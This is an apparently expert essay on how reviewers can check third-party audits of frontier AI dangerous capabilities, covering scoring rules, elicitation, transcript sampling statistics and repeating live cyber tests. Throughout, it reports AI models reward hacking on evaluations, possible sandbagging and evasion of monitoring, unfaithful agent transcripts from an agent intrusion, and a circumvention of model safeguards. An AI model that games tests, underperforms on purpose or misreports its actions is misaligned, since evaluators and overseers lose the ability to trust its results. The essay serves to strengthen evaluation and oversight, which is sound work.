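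Scoring is harder because it combines rules with judgements about particular runs. The auditor counted shortcuts as failures, and without that rule the score would be 20. The rule makes sense if the model found the flag in a file left behind by mistake. It makes much less sense if the model broke into the computer that was grading it, since finding an unintended way into a computer is roughly what the test measures. A reviewer can assess this as well as the auditor can, after reading the six transcripts with someone who understands them. Counting the four refusals as successes too would raise the score to 24, but nobody knows whether the model would have solved those tasks.

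METR (2026) had a much larger problem of this kind with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In some tasks the model had slipped exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests, and in another it had extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate of the length of task the model could complete half the time depended heavily on how it treated such runs:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
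|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | None given |

METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model was below OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, based on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. A reviewer could spend a month on the cheating rule and change the estimate more than twentyfold without affecting METR's main conclusion, so the time would be better spent checking OpenAI's benchmark scores.

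Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors register their questions, metrics and criteria for success before they see any results. A scoring rule that the auditor fixed in advance deserves more trust than one chosen after it could see which rule would keep the model below 25. The reviewer should also ask how the auditor found the six shortcuts. If an AI system scanned the transcripts, the auditor should have checked a sample of its decisions against human ones, as the International Network advises. Otherwise the system may have missed other shortcuts or flagged legitimate solutions.

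A reviewer should defer to the penetration tester's observations more than to anything else in the specimen. She watched the model lose its way, changed her hints in response, and noticed things she did not write down. The reviewer can read the session log but cannot repeat the session, and so should accept her account of what happened unless there is strong evidence against it, such as a log in which the model carries out a twelve-step plan.

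That deference covers what she saw, which is that the model kept losing track of its plans over two days. A prediction that it would fail in every long attack needs other support.

### Elicitation

How far the reviewer defers to the auditor's judgment that elicitation was adequate should depend on a record of what the auditor tried. The auditor usually knows more about how to get the best out of the model, having spent weeks trying, but an auditor that gave up after one prompt would also report that its elicitation was adequate.

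It is not yet clear whether a reasonable evaluator would have done the same. NIST, the American standards agency, wrote in early 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations were "only beginning to emerge". An auditor cannot yet earn much trust by following professional custom, so it has to show what it did.

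The International Network recommends that evaluators record which settings they tried, which they dropped and why, so that others can judge whether the final test was fair. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, go further and call for independent review of both the elicitation report and the transcripts of individual runs. For the most demanding cases, they suggest that evaluators keep improving the prompts, tools and training until the model no longer fails for spurious reasons and further effort brings diminishing returns.

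Suppose the auditor in the specimen raised the token budget in three steps and got scores of 9, 13 and 14. The shrinking gains give the reviewer a decent reason to accept the finding that the auditor had drawn out the model's best performance, without repeating the work. If the scores were 4, 9 and 14, the model was still improving steadily when the auditor stopped, so that finding would be wrong even though the count of 14 was correct.

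The amount of elicitation effort needed depends on the attacker. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the EU's Code of Practice as requiring at least state-of-the-art elicitation that matches both the capabilities of likely misusers and the model's expected use. Goemans and colleagues think limited elicitation may be enough where the attackers are unsophisticated. The specimen concerns untrained attackers, but they can download a harness that an expert has built, so the reviewer should still ask whether the auditor tried the best publicly available harnesses.

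An auditor can also inflate a model's score by refining prompts on the same tasks used for the final test. The International Network warns against this and suggests holding back 20–30% of the tasks for that test. With 50 tasks, that leaves only 10 to 15, too few for a threshold of 25 to make sense. If the auditor ignored this advice, the reviewer should note the fault. But the score was then probably too high, which makes a finding that the model is below the threshold safer, so the fault is no reason to reject that finding.

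If the auditor has no record of its elicitation effort, the reviewer should not defer to the finding at all. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification, and a reviewer could do the same if the developer is withholding the elicitation records.

### Whether the tasks stand in for real attacks

Goemans and colleagues wrote the closest existing template for dividing up such a report. It takes a developer's argument that a model lacks the capability for serious cyberattacks and breaks it into claims that evidence can support. It starts with a particular attacker, method and target, such as a person without technical skills looking for weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The developer then chooses proxy tasks, sets a passing score, and runs the test. At each step, the developer must defend the assumption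 that connects that step to the previous one, for example that a model which fails the tasks could not help with the real attack.

Under the template, the figure of 25 needs its own evidence. Goemans and colleagues would ideally test how complete beginners and cybersecurity apprentices perform on the same tasks with only internet search. If apprentices typically solve 25, a model that solves 14 probably can't raise a beginner to their level by itself. But if someone chose 25 because it is half of 50, a score of 14 is very little evidence of that.

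A security expert working for the reviewer can judge whether the 50 tasks resemble real attacks as well as the auditor can. The answer depends on what real attacks are like, and running the test mainly shows how the model handles these tasks. The Frontier Model Forum suggests asking whether capture-the-flag exercises test offensive skill or only puzzle-solving. These exercises are popular partly because a computer can score them easily, and the International Network warns that automated grading pushes evaluators towards whatever a machine can score. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) similarly criticises grand claims about general reasoning that rest on narrow benchmarks such as graduate-level exam questions.

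The argument from failure is strongest when the tasks are easy, because a model that cannot manage a basic attack is unlikely to manage a sophisticated one. If the auditor chose 50 very hard tasks, the model might fail most of them and still be a great help to a beginner.

### The threshold and the remaining risk

The reviewer should read the threshold afresh, like the patent in *Teva*, because small differences in wording can change the answer. If the reviewer drops the 3 tasks with the broken tool and counts the shortcuts and refusals as successes, the model has solved 24 of 47 tasks. That crosses a threshold of "half the tasks" but not a threshold of "25 tasks". The policy should also specify how many attempts the model gets at each task, since a model will usually solve more tasks with ten attempts at each than with one.

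Threshold names need equally careful reading. In June 2026 METR wrote that it did not believe GPT-5.6 Sol met the Critical threshold for self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published two weeks later, states that the model does not reach the High threshold, which is lower. METR's conclusion is compatible with OpenAI's but does not confirm it, because a model between High and Critical would also fit what METR wrote. A customer who read only that an independent evaluator had found the model "below the threshold" could easily miss the difference.

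In the specimen, nobody wrote that the remaining risk was acceptable. But a model below the threshold normally skips the stage at which the developer considers that question, so releasing it treats the risk as acceptable. Goemans and colleagues leave the acceptable level of risk out of their template because it is a normative choice that also depends on the model's benefits. Skill at testing models gives an auditor no special authority to decide how much danger other people should accept. A regulator with the legal power to decide can make its own judgment, and a hospital can decide for its own purposes. A reviewer with no such responsibility should state that the audit leaves the question open.

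### Can the findings be separated?

An auditor could object that this division is artificial. The International Network says that the purpose of an evaluation shapes every later decision, from the choice of benchmarks to the scoring and reporting. Someone who worries about hostile governments will choose different tasks from someone who worries about bored teenagers, and will do more elicitation. A reviewer who treats the choice of tasks as technical and defers to the auditor may therefore accept the auditor's view of the risk without noticing. Goemans and colleagues point out that commercial pressure could also lead evaluators to choose tasks the model does badly on.

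A reviewer can examine findings separately even though, as the objection says, they depend on one another, provided the report makes the dependence explicit. For example, "The elicitation was adequate" combines a view of who might attack with a judgement about testing. If the report instead says "The elicitation was adequate for an attacker with no training", the reviewer can judge the choice of attacker independently and defer to the auditor on the testing. If the reviewer decides that trained criminals matter too, the auditor has to do more work on them, but the finding about untrained attackers can stand. The reviewer should settle the choice of attacker first, because changing it later could mean reviewing almost everything again.

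Some choices are hard to divide this way. The difficulty of the 50 tasks reflects both a technical judgement and an opinion about which attacks matter, and the auditor may not know how much each contributed. The reviewer should apply the less deferential standard to such choices. Auditors may fairly object that a reviewer could then treat any technical disagreement as one about risk and judge the matter afresh, so the reviewer should have to state which view of the risk it rejects and why.

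Dividing the report is also risky, because small doubts about separate findings can add up. Goemans and colleagues suggest attaching probabilities to the claims in a safety argument and carrying them through to the conclusion. If each of the five findings behind "threshold not reached" had a 90% chance of being right, and the errors were independent, the chance that all five were right would be about 59%. This figure is only an illustration, because real errors are rarely independent and many would be too small to change the conclusion. A simpler precaution is to recalculate the score with every doubtful run counted as a success. In the specimen, counting the shortcuts, refusals and broken tasks this way would raise the score from 14 to 27, two above the threshold.

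## Checking evidence on paper

A reviewer can read a score file or a transcript as closely as the auditor did, usually for much less than a new test would cost. The order of the checks matters because a reviewer who begins with the scoring rule may discover weeks later that a third of the runs were missing from the file. The reviewer should first confirm that the record is complete, genuine and about the right model, then recompute the main figures, read a sample of transcripts, rescore the disputed runs, and check whether the conclusion holds when the analyst's choices are varied.

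### Is the record complete?

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) provides a useful checklist. It proposed a standard for how developers should report tests of chemical and biological capabilities, with 28 criteria in six groups. A report earns one point for fully satisfying a criterion and half a point for meeting a stated minimum. Much of the list applies equally well to an auditor's file and to other dangers such as hacking.

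| Group | What the file should contain | Use to the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The capability and type of attacker in question; scores that would rule the capability in or out; a sample question and answer | Judging whether the test fits the finding |
| Construction and grading | Number of questions; answer format; origin of the answer key; how the graders worked and how often they agreed | Regrading a sample |
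| Elicitation | Model version; active safeguards; prompts, tools and budgets | Matching the test to the model and seeing what the auditor tried |
| Performance | Average or best scores; uncertainty; number of runs; results under other conditions | Recomputing the figures |
| Baseline | Human scores, with the participants' qualifications, time and incentives, or a reason for having none | Seeing whether a score is high |
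| Interpretation | The conclusion; results that would have changed it; time available before release; disagreements | Comparing the conclusion with the evidence |

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to three developers' reports from spring 2025, which were among the most detailed of their time. All three failed to meet the same seven criteria. They lacked sample questions, full details of elicitation, and a statement of which results would have changed the conclusion. Reporting may have improved since, but a reviewer should ask for those three items specifically, because without them it is hard to tell whether a low score is evidence of low capability.

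A missing baseline can also hide how capable a model is. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. (On one of the six, the humans had taken a harder version, so that comparison flatters the model.)

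STREAM has limits as a tool for review. It covers benchmarks, not red teaming or uplift studies, and it grades only the reporting, so a badly flawed test can earn full marks if the report describes it thoroughly. Two of its authors worked at METR and two at SecureBio, organizations whose work a reviewer might be checking. A reviewer who applies STREAM to a METR audit is therefore using a standard that METR helped to make. STREAM also lets developers leave out sensitive details if an independent party attests to them. That is reasonable for a public report, but a second reviewer under a duty of secrecy should ask to see the details.

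A checklist of this kind shows whether each type of record is present, but not whether the records cover every run. To check that, the reviewer needs a list of all the runs the auditor started, including abandoned ones, to compare with the score files and transcripts. The developer's usage logs, which record the times of queries to the model, are a good third source because the auditor does not control them.

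METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), its report with Redwood Research on the Hugging Face attack, includes a check of this type. The researchers had records of the messages the agents had exchanged, as well as the agents' own transcripts. They picked 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. From this they concluded that the agents in their set had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages, but that the transcripts captured only a bit over 90% of the activity, since most transcripts had small gaps. Without two sets of records to compare, they would have had little idea how much was missing.

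### Is it genuine?

The reviewer should ask for the original files with their dates, not copies pasted into a report. The best protection against later changes is a hash, a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file and that changes if anyone alters the file. If the auditor sends the hashes to an outsider on the day of the test, the reviewer can recalculate them a year later and confirm that the files are the same. But a hash made the day before the review began proves almost nothing about whether anyone changed the file before then.

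A hash also cannot show that a file was accurate to begin with. Agent transcripts can misrepresent what the agent did. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR estimated that roughly 7% of some 1,300 transcripts were unfaithful in places, always on a small scale. Those agents had taken part in a serious incident, so the rate in ordinary tests may be much lower. For an important finding, though, the reviewer should compare a few transcripts with logs from a system that the agent could not reach. METR made limited use of such a source in the same investigation when it had to reconstruct the times of the agents' actions. It tested its method against exact times for 20 actions, which OpenAI retrieved separately.

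### Matching the record to the model

One product name can cover several versions of a model. For example, METR had both the final version and a "railfree" one for its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. STREAM requires a report to state which version each test used, whether it was identical to the released one, and which safeguards were active. If the testers used only an earlier version, the report gets full credit only if it estimates how much that version's abilities differed from the released model's.

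The reviewer should check the version identifier in each run's log against the developer's release records, since the title page may give only the product name. If testing took several weeks, the developer may have updated the model partway through, and the combined score would then mix results from different versions.

A version without safeguards may not show the most capability, even though it does not refuse. McCaslin and colleagues mention an OpenAI model report in which the version with safeguards scored higher on two chemical and biological tests, possibly because the extra training that removes refusals also damages a model's skills. If the file contains results for both versions, the reviewer should start from the higher score.

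### Recomputing the headline figures

The recalculation should start from the individual runs, because totals can hide how the auditor got them. For example, a model with a 20% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt has about a 67% chance of solving it at least once in five attempts. An auditor could honestly report either figure, and only the run files would show which one the auditor chose.

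Averages can mislead too. McCaslin and colleagues expect the mean and the maximum to be the most informative figures in most cases, since a single dangerous answer may be enough to do harm. OpenAI suggests that reports also consider the expected cost of each success. If an attack works one time in ten and each attempt costs $20, a success costs $200 on average. A report that the model fails 90% of the time would be accurate, but $200 would deter few criminals.

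Recomputing an auditor's figures catches arithmetic errors and little else. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon (its term for the length of task a model can complete) at roughly 13 hours. According to OpenAI, the estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers removed the reward-hacked successes. A second reviewer who repeated the original calculation would presumably have got roughly 13 hours again, because the mistake was in the scores, and finding it required looking at what the model had done.

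### Reading a sample of transcripts

A reviewer rarely has time to read every transcript, but can use a random sample to put a likely upper limit on the scoring error rate. If 5% of the transcripts are wrongly scored, each random draw has a 95% chance of being correctly scored, and the chance that all *n* draws are correct is 0.95ⁿ. This chance first falls below 5% at 59 draws, where it is 4.8%. So if the reviewer reads 59 random transcripts and finds no errors, either the error rate is below 5% or the sample had less than a 5% chance of being free of errors. Statisticians call this 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%.

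If the reviewer wants to allow one error, a sample of 59 is too small, because a file with a 5% error rate would produce at most one error in 59 draws about 20% of the time. Reducing that chance to just under 5% takes 93 draws, with a 0.8% chance of no errors and a 4.1% chance of exactly one.

The reviewer must choose between the two plans before starting. Someone who reads 59, finds an error and only then decides to read 34 more gives the auditor a second chance, and would pass a file with a 5% error rate about 7.5% of the time.

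All of this depends on random selection. Suppose an auditor has 1,000 transcripts and has scored 200 of them wrongly. The chance that 59 random draws would miss every error is about two in a million. But if the auditor picks the 59, it can take them all from the 800 correctly scored ones, and the reviewer will see no errors. A clean sample that the auditor chose therefore shows only that at least 59 transcripts in the file were scored correctly.

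Even an honest auditor who is asked for example transcripts will tend to send short, tidy ones, and scoring errors are more likely in long, confusing ones. The reviewer should therefore get the complete list of runs, pick runs from it with a random number generator, and request those transcripts. If the auditor cannot find one, the reviewer should treat it as an error, because accepting a replacement would let the auditor leave out embarrassing transcripts by saying they were lost.

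A keyword search does not produce a random sample. The first batch of about 285 transcripts that METR and Redwood received from OpenAI came from a search for signs of the intrusion. That was a sensible way to learn how the attack worked, but it could not show how common such behaviour was among OpenAI's agents.

The right sample size depends on how close the score is to the threshold. In the earlier specimen, with 50 tasks and one run of each, the reviewer should read every transcript. In a version ten times larger, with 140 successes in 500 runs and a threshold of 250, the conclusion would be wrong only if the auditor had marked at least 110 successes as failures. That is 22% of the runs, and 13 randomly chosen transcripts with no scoring errors are enough to rule it out at 95% confidence. If the model had succeeded in 240 runs, ten errors would reverse the conclusion, and the same formula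 gives a sample of 149 transcripts. So 59 is a convenient default, but some audits need fewer transcripts and others need more.

The arithmetic also assumes that the reader notices every error. A reader who notices only half of them can conclude from 59 apparently clean transcripts only that the error rate is below about 10%, not 5%. It therefore helps to read with someone who can recognize a broken tool or a leaked answer. OpenAI describes broken problems as common enough to count as a standard risk, and its examples include unreliable services and software histories that contain the correct answer.

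Besides the random sample, the reviewer should read some transcripts chosen for a reason and exclude them from the error rate. If the finding is that the model is below the threshold, the most useful transcripts are failures that came close to success, refusals, and runs that stopped because the budget ran out. If the finding is that the model has crossed the threshold, the most useful are successes on the longest tasks. In its June progress report, METR (2026) found that agents had cheated in some apparently successful runs on long tasks. Rogero (2026) argues in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* that models increasingly cheat on tests and may cheat more severely when they get stuck. Rogero wrote it for MIRI, which has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, but METR's experience with its own tests is consistent with this argument.

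AI systems can help with the reading, but they are unreliable. In the Hugging Face investigation, one of METR's AI analysts missed a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading, so their summaries could make a plainly deceptive act look fairly innocent. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol for this work, although other copies of the model had taken part in the attack, and acknowledged that it could not rule out deliberate deception.

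It would be safer to have AI search the whole file for suspicious runs while people read the random sample. The AI reader should not be from the same family as the model under test, since McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that automated graders recognise and favour output from related models. The reviewer should also test the AI reader on transcripts where the right answer is known. According to METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025), the AI Security Institute has tested monitoring systems this way using MALT, METR's published dataset of behaviours that threaten the integrity of evaluations.

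### Rescoring the disputed runs

When the reviewer finds runs that the auditor may have scored wrongly, someone has to rescore them. A single reader who already knows the auditor's score, and which score would change the conclusion, will struggle to be impartial.

Reed and colleagues' procedure for grading model reports would also suit transcripts. For most of the tests, two analysts worked independently and noted the evidence and a short reason for each judgement. All three authors then discussed the disagreements and voted on the few they could not resolve. They sent the results to the companies and considered their objections. This took more effort than a single reading, but it left written reasons that a later reader could dispute. For an audit, the reviewer should also hide the original scores from both readers and give the auditor a chance to object.

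The reviewer should report how often the readers agreed, but the plain percentage can mislead when successes are rare. Suppose two readers each mark 10 of 100 runs as successes, and only 5 of those are the same runs. They agree on 90 runs, but they would agree on 82 on average if each had marked 10 runs at random. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance (8 runs) by the most that was possible (18 runs). Here it is about 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. This low figure better reflects the readers' disagreement about what counts as a success. In that case, the scoring rule needs rewriting before anyone scores more runs.

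OpenAI recommends that reports show which successes the evaluators disqualified, why, and how much the result depends on those decisions. A second reviewer with that list could read and judge each disqualified run in a few days, without having to find the runs again first.

### Varying the analyst's choices

Rescoring finds runs where the auditor misapplied its own rule. The auditor also chose that rule, how to treat refusals, which tasks to leave out and how many attempts to count. The reviewer should list these choices, change each one to a reasonable alternative, and check whether the conclusion still holds. The reviewer should then change all the doubtful choices together in the direction least favourable to the finding, which is how the specimen's score went from 14 to 27.

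The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3, 71 or more than 270 hours, depending on whether METR counted cheated runs as failures, left them out or counted them as successes. The estimates can differ this much even if everyone reads the transcripts correctly. METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids, and detected more of it in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic harness.

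Each rule depends on an assumption about what the model would have done without cheating. Scoring the run as a failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, while scoring it as a success assumes that it could, or that the difference does not matter. Excluding cheating runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. The resulting interval was too wide for the figure of 71 to be treated as a compromise between the other two.

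METR's usual rule, scoring cheating as failure, is cautious when the claim is that a model is highly capable, but it is the least cautious of the three rules when the claim is that the model is below a threshold. A reviewer of a below-threshold finding should therefore insist on seeing the result with cheating counted as success. For GPT-5.6 Sol, that result lies far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks, so these runs cannot settle the question, and METR relied on other evidence for its conclusion. Reading more transcripts would not have helped much, because a transcript of a run in which the model cheated doesn't show how it would have done without cheating. METR also thinks that the wording of the instructions affects how often models cheat, so the same model might have produced a different figure with a different prompt.

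The answer format of a test can also hide a difference between models. OpenAI's April 2025 report on its o3 model included a virology test in which the model had to choose one correct answer. Both o3 and its predecessor, o1, scored 59%, which suggested no progress. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran both models on a harder version that required every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against o1's 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that scores on the easier version may have been close to their ceiling. SecureBio published its recommended method only after the o3 report came out, so OpenAI had not ignored its advice. But a reviewer who saw two equal scores on an easy format should have asked for a harder one.

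Sometimes a recheck supports the original conclusion. METR (2026) recalculated the time horizons of 14 models with new tasks and new software, and the new values mostly fell within the old confidence intervals. This is reassuring, though a new value can easily fall within an interval as wide as GPT-5.6 Sol's, which runs from 5 to 40 hours. METR left out 19 older models, partly because some were no longer publicly available, so a reviewer who wants to repeat such a check on an old audit may not be able to access the model.

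### What paper cannot show

The reviewer can't find missing tests by reading the file alone, but can compare it with a test plan written before the results came in and with the list of threats in the developer's policy. Planned tests that are missing from the file are easy to spot, but the reviewer needs an expert to identify dangers that neither the plan nor the file covers.

Transcripts only partly reveal weak elicitation. They show which prompts and tools the auditor tried, and a reader may notice that the agent kept losing track of earlier steps or ran out of tokens just as it was making progress. Either is a good reason to doubt a low score. But transcripts do not show how well the model would have done with a better harness, and a quick, clean failure may look the same whether the model lacked the skill or was sandbagging. METR makes a related point about GPT-5.6 Sol, whose misbehaviour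 was fairly obvious. If later models seem better behaved, they may have improved or may have learned to evade monitoring. METR thinks evaluators cannot determine which from a traditional pre-release evaluation, because finding out requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

The file may also leave out conversations. A tester might try a few prompts in an ordinary chat window, get an alarming answer and never log it. Conversations between people can also be missing. METR's agreement with OpenAI on GPT-5.6 Sol required OpenAI to review and approve METR's post, but they had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material and would not judge the conclusions. METR disclosed both the requirement and the understanding, and added that OpenAI could still have legally blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information. Without that disclosure,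 a reviewer who saw only the contract would have thought that OpenAI had approved the findings, and one who saw only the post would not have known that OpenAI had any say.

Even a full set of transcripts can confuse people who were not there. METR and Redwood at first thought a label that recurred in the agents' messages referred to a stage of a project, and learned only during their third visit to OpenAI that it was an agent's name. They had spoken to nine of the company's researchers in some depth, partly to understand how OpenAI had put the data together. A second reviewer with the same files but without those conversations could easily make the same mistake and have nobody to correct it.

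## Checking evidence from live testing, interviews and trials

Some of an auditor's evidence comes from events that end before the review begins, such as a day of expert red teaming, an agent's attack on a simulated network, a laboratory trial with volunteers, or an interview with an engineer. The reviewer can read whatever the auditor wrote down, but checking what went unrecorded usually means repeating part of the work, watching the next round, or talking to the people who were there.

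### Why live results are hard to check

A live result depends partly on who ran the test. An experienced virologist will notice a subtly wrong answer and question the model further, where a beginner would move on. The result also depends on the course of the conversation. Each question follows from the last reply, so a reviewer who resends only the tester's opening question repeats very little of the session. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic argued in November 2026 that single-prompt tests may not reveal how models behave as a conversation develops.

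More realistic tests are harder to repeat. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, explains in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that testing a system of several agents instead of one model adds many sources of variance. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which tested AI systems on realistic simulated networks, found that results varied a lot from run to run.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) uses two kinds of expert red teaming, scenario-based and goal-based probing, and scenario-based probing is much easier to repeat. The tester works through fixed steps, so a second tester can follow them and compare the replies. In goal-based probing, the tester starts with a broad aim, such as making a lot of money, and sees how far the model gets. Two good testers may never ask the same question, so the reviewer can compare only how far the model got with each.

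| Evidence | What to record at the time | What a reviewer can repeat | What a repeat cannot recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent test | Model version, harness, budget, every action, state of the target computers | The recorded actions; fresh runs if the version still exists | Faults in the original environment that left no trace |
| Expert red teaming | The whole exchange, the tester's reasons, any hints | A session with another expert | The first tester's judgement |
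| Trial with volunteers | Plan, group assignments, raw measurements, chat logs | The scoring and the analysis | The volunteers' inexperience |
| Interview | Questions, near-verbatim answers, who was present | A second conversation | The first, unprepared answer |

### Recording the test and freezing the model

The auditor has to arrange most of this before the test. AISI writes up its methods and scoring rules and drafts its report before it gets access to a model. It leaves the final prompts and set-up open because testers need to adapt them to the model. The plan shows a reviewer what the auditor meant to do, but the auditor also needs to log each change as it happens. A red teamer could speak into a recorder whenever she abandons a line of questions, which takes seconds and preserves reasoning that a chat log leaves out.

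AISI has suggested that developers guarantee not to log its tests, to protect the tests' integrity. That is reasonable, but a reviewer could then not use the developer's usage logs to check that the auditor handed over every run. As a compromise, the developer could keep the time of each query and delete the content.

The auditor should keep the raw exchanges as well as the verdicts, because a later reviewer may define the behaviour differently and could not rescore the results from the verdicts alone. In Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, a stricter definition of deception cut the rate of covert action in one test environment from 57% to 2.1%.

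Repeating a test also requires the same version of the model. Developers save successive versions, called checkpoints, and may give evaluators more than one. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model completed a simulated attack on a corporate network, called The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. The model failed to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control systems. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. A reviewer who repeated the April test on the newer checkpoint might have concluded that AISI was wrong about Cooling Tower.

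Besides the checkpoint, repeating a test requires the original harness and environment, so the auditor should keep a copy of both. The environment alone can cause a failure. In one session in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), an AI attacker took over only 6 of 13 computers because some crashed. In a second session on the same network, it took over 11, which the researchers counted as conquering the network.

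Evaluators who want to retest a system may not be able to. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI found a way around OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.5 but could not properly test whether the final version had fixed the problem.

### Replaying a success

A reported success is usually the easiest live result to check. If an agent broke into a practice network, the reviewer can confirm that the attack was real by running the logged commands against a fresh copy of the network, without access to the model.

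When a model produces a working attack, the reviewer must read the transcript to find out whether the model worked it out by itself. The attack could also have come from a tester's hint, a leaked answer or a shortcut that the test designers overlooked. Some models take such shortcuts, known as reward hacking, more often than others. In the Gray Swan tests that UA.News describes, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of reward hacking and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest. A reported success by Gemini 3.8 Flash therefore deserves a closer reading.

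Nobody can safely confirm a reported success in biology by making the pathogen. The closest substitute is to have two experts each judge whether the model's instructions are accurate and complete, without knowing what the first tester thought.

A success that passes these checks proves that the model can do the task in that set-up, so the reviewer does not have to see it happen again. Rerunning the model from the start measures how often it succeeds. If the true success rate is 10%, 20 fresh runs will contain no success about 12% of the time, so a second team that saw none would have little reason to call the first success a mistake.

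Some researchers use a stricter rule, which helps when comparing generations of models but is poor for ruling out a danger. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks and counted a task as reliably unlocked only if a model solved it in at least two of five runs. This excludes lucky successes, but a model that succeeds one time in ten would fail this test about 92% of the time, and an attacker can keep trying.

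Showing that the model can do the task does not prove that it crosses a threshold. Mythos Preview's successes on The Last Ones were genuine, but AISI would not say whether the model could attack well-defended systems, because AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders and there is no penalty for setting off alarms.

### What a failure is worth

A failure to find a capability is evidence that it is absent only in proportion to the effort spent looking for it. Effort includes the number of runs, the budget for each, and the skill of the people who set them up. Only the number of runs is easy to turn into a probability.

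Suppose an auditor ran a task 20 times and the model never succeeded. By the same arithmetic as for an error-free sample of transcripts, the model might still succeed up to about 14% of the time at 95% confidence, since 0.86²⁰ is about 5%. Here is how the limit changes with the number of runs:

| Runs without a success | Highest success rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
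| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 40 | 7% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

These limits apply only to the version, harness and budget that the auditor used, and they assume that the runs are independent. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* describes the outcome of the third of four sessions on one network as "re-confirmed access", which suggests that the session built on an earlier one. A reviewer shouldn't treat sessions like these as independent runs.

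Whether 14% is low enough depends on what an attacker can afford. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* puts the average cost of a run with a 50-million-token limit at around $10. At that price, $5,000 buys 500 runs, and a model with a 1% success rate would almost certainly succeed at least once. To rule out a 1% rate on one task, an auditor would need about 300 runs without a success, costing roughly $3,000, which is cheap for one task but not for a whole set. However, a real attacker would find it hard to make 500 attempts on a defended network without being noticed.

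Developers can fairly object that, by this reasoning, no number of failed attempts could clear a model. To address this, the parties can agree before the test what success rate and budget would matter for the attacker in question. The auditor can then stop once it has ruled out that rate, and the reviewer must either accept the stopping point or explain why the attacker is more dangerous than the auditor assumed.

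AISI was right to be cautious when Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower. It warned that the failure did not necessarily show the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary office network that came first. A newer checkpoint succeeded within a few weeks. That doesn't prove the older one could have done it, but a reader who had taken the first result as proof of safety would have had to reconsider.

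Small numbers of runs also make it hard to compare versions. The two checkpoints scored 3 of 10 and 6 of 10 on The Last Ones. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.37 for this difference, meaning that two equally capable checkpoints would differ by at least this much in about 37% of such comparisons. The newer checkpoint may well be better, and its success on Cooling Tower is some evidence of that. But AISI would have needed more than 40 runs of each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 30% and 60%.

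The same caution applies to two reported scores for GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones. In its system card, the report a developer publishes with a new model, OpenAI gives AISI's result as 1 of 10. AISI's post in May gives 3 of 10 and does not explain the change. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size (p is about 0.58), but so could a different checkpoint or set-up. A reviewer would need the run logs to tell which explanation is right.

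### Repeating a sample with a second team

A second team should state its token budget before it starts and use at least as many tokens per run as the auditor did. On AISI's simulated networks, a tenfold increase in budget improved performance by up to 59%, so a second team that failed with the smaller budget would have shown very little about the auditor's result. In AISI's separate tests of shorter hacking tasks, about 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. GPT-5.5 solved five of AISI's six longest tasks on every attempt with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit.

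A larger token budget raises scores less in some fields. McFadyen and colleagues raised the budget for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, from 1 million to 10 million tokens, and the average score rose by about 12 percentage points. On a software engineering benchmark and a medical one, going beyond the usual budget added about 0.3 points. A reviewer could probably keep the auditor's budget for a coding test. Doing so for a hacking test would be risky, because all ten models that took the shorter hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens.

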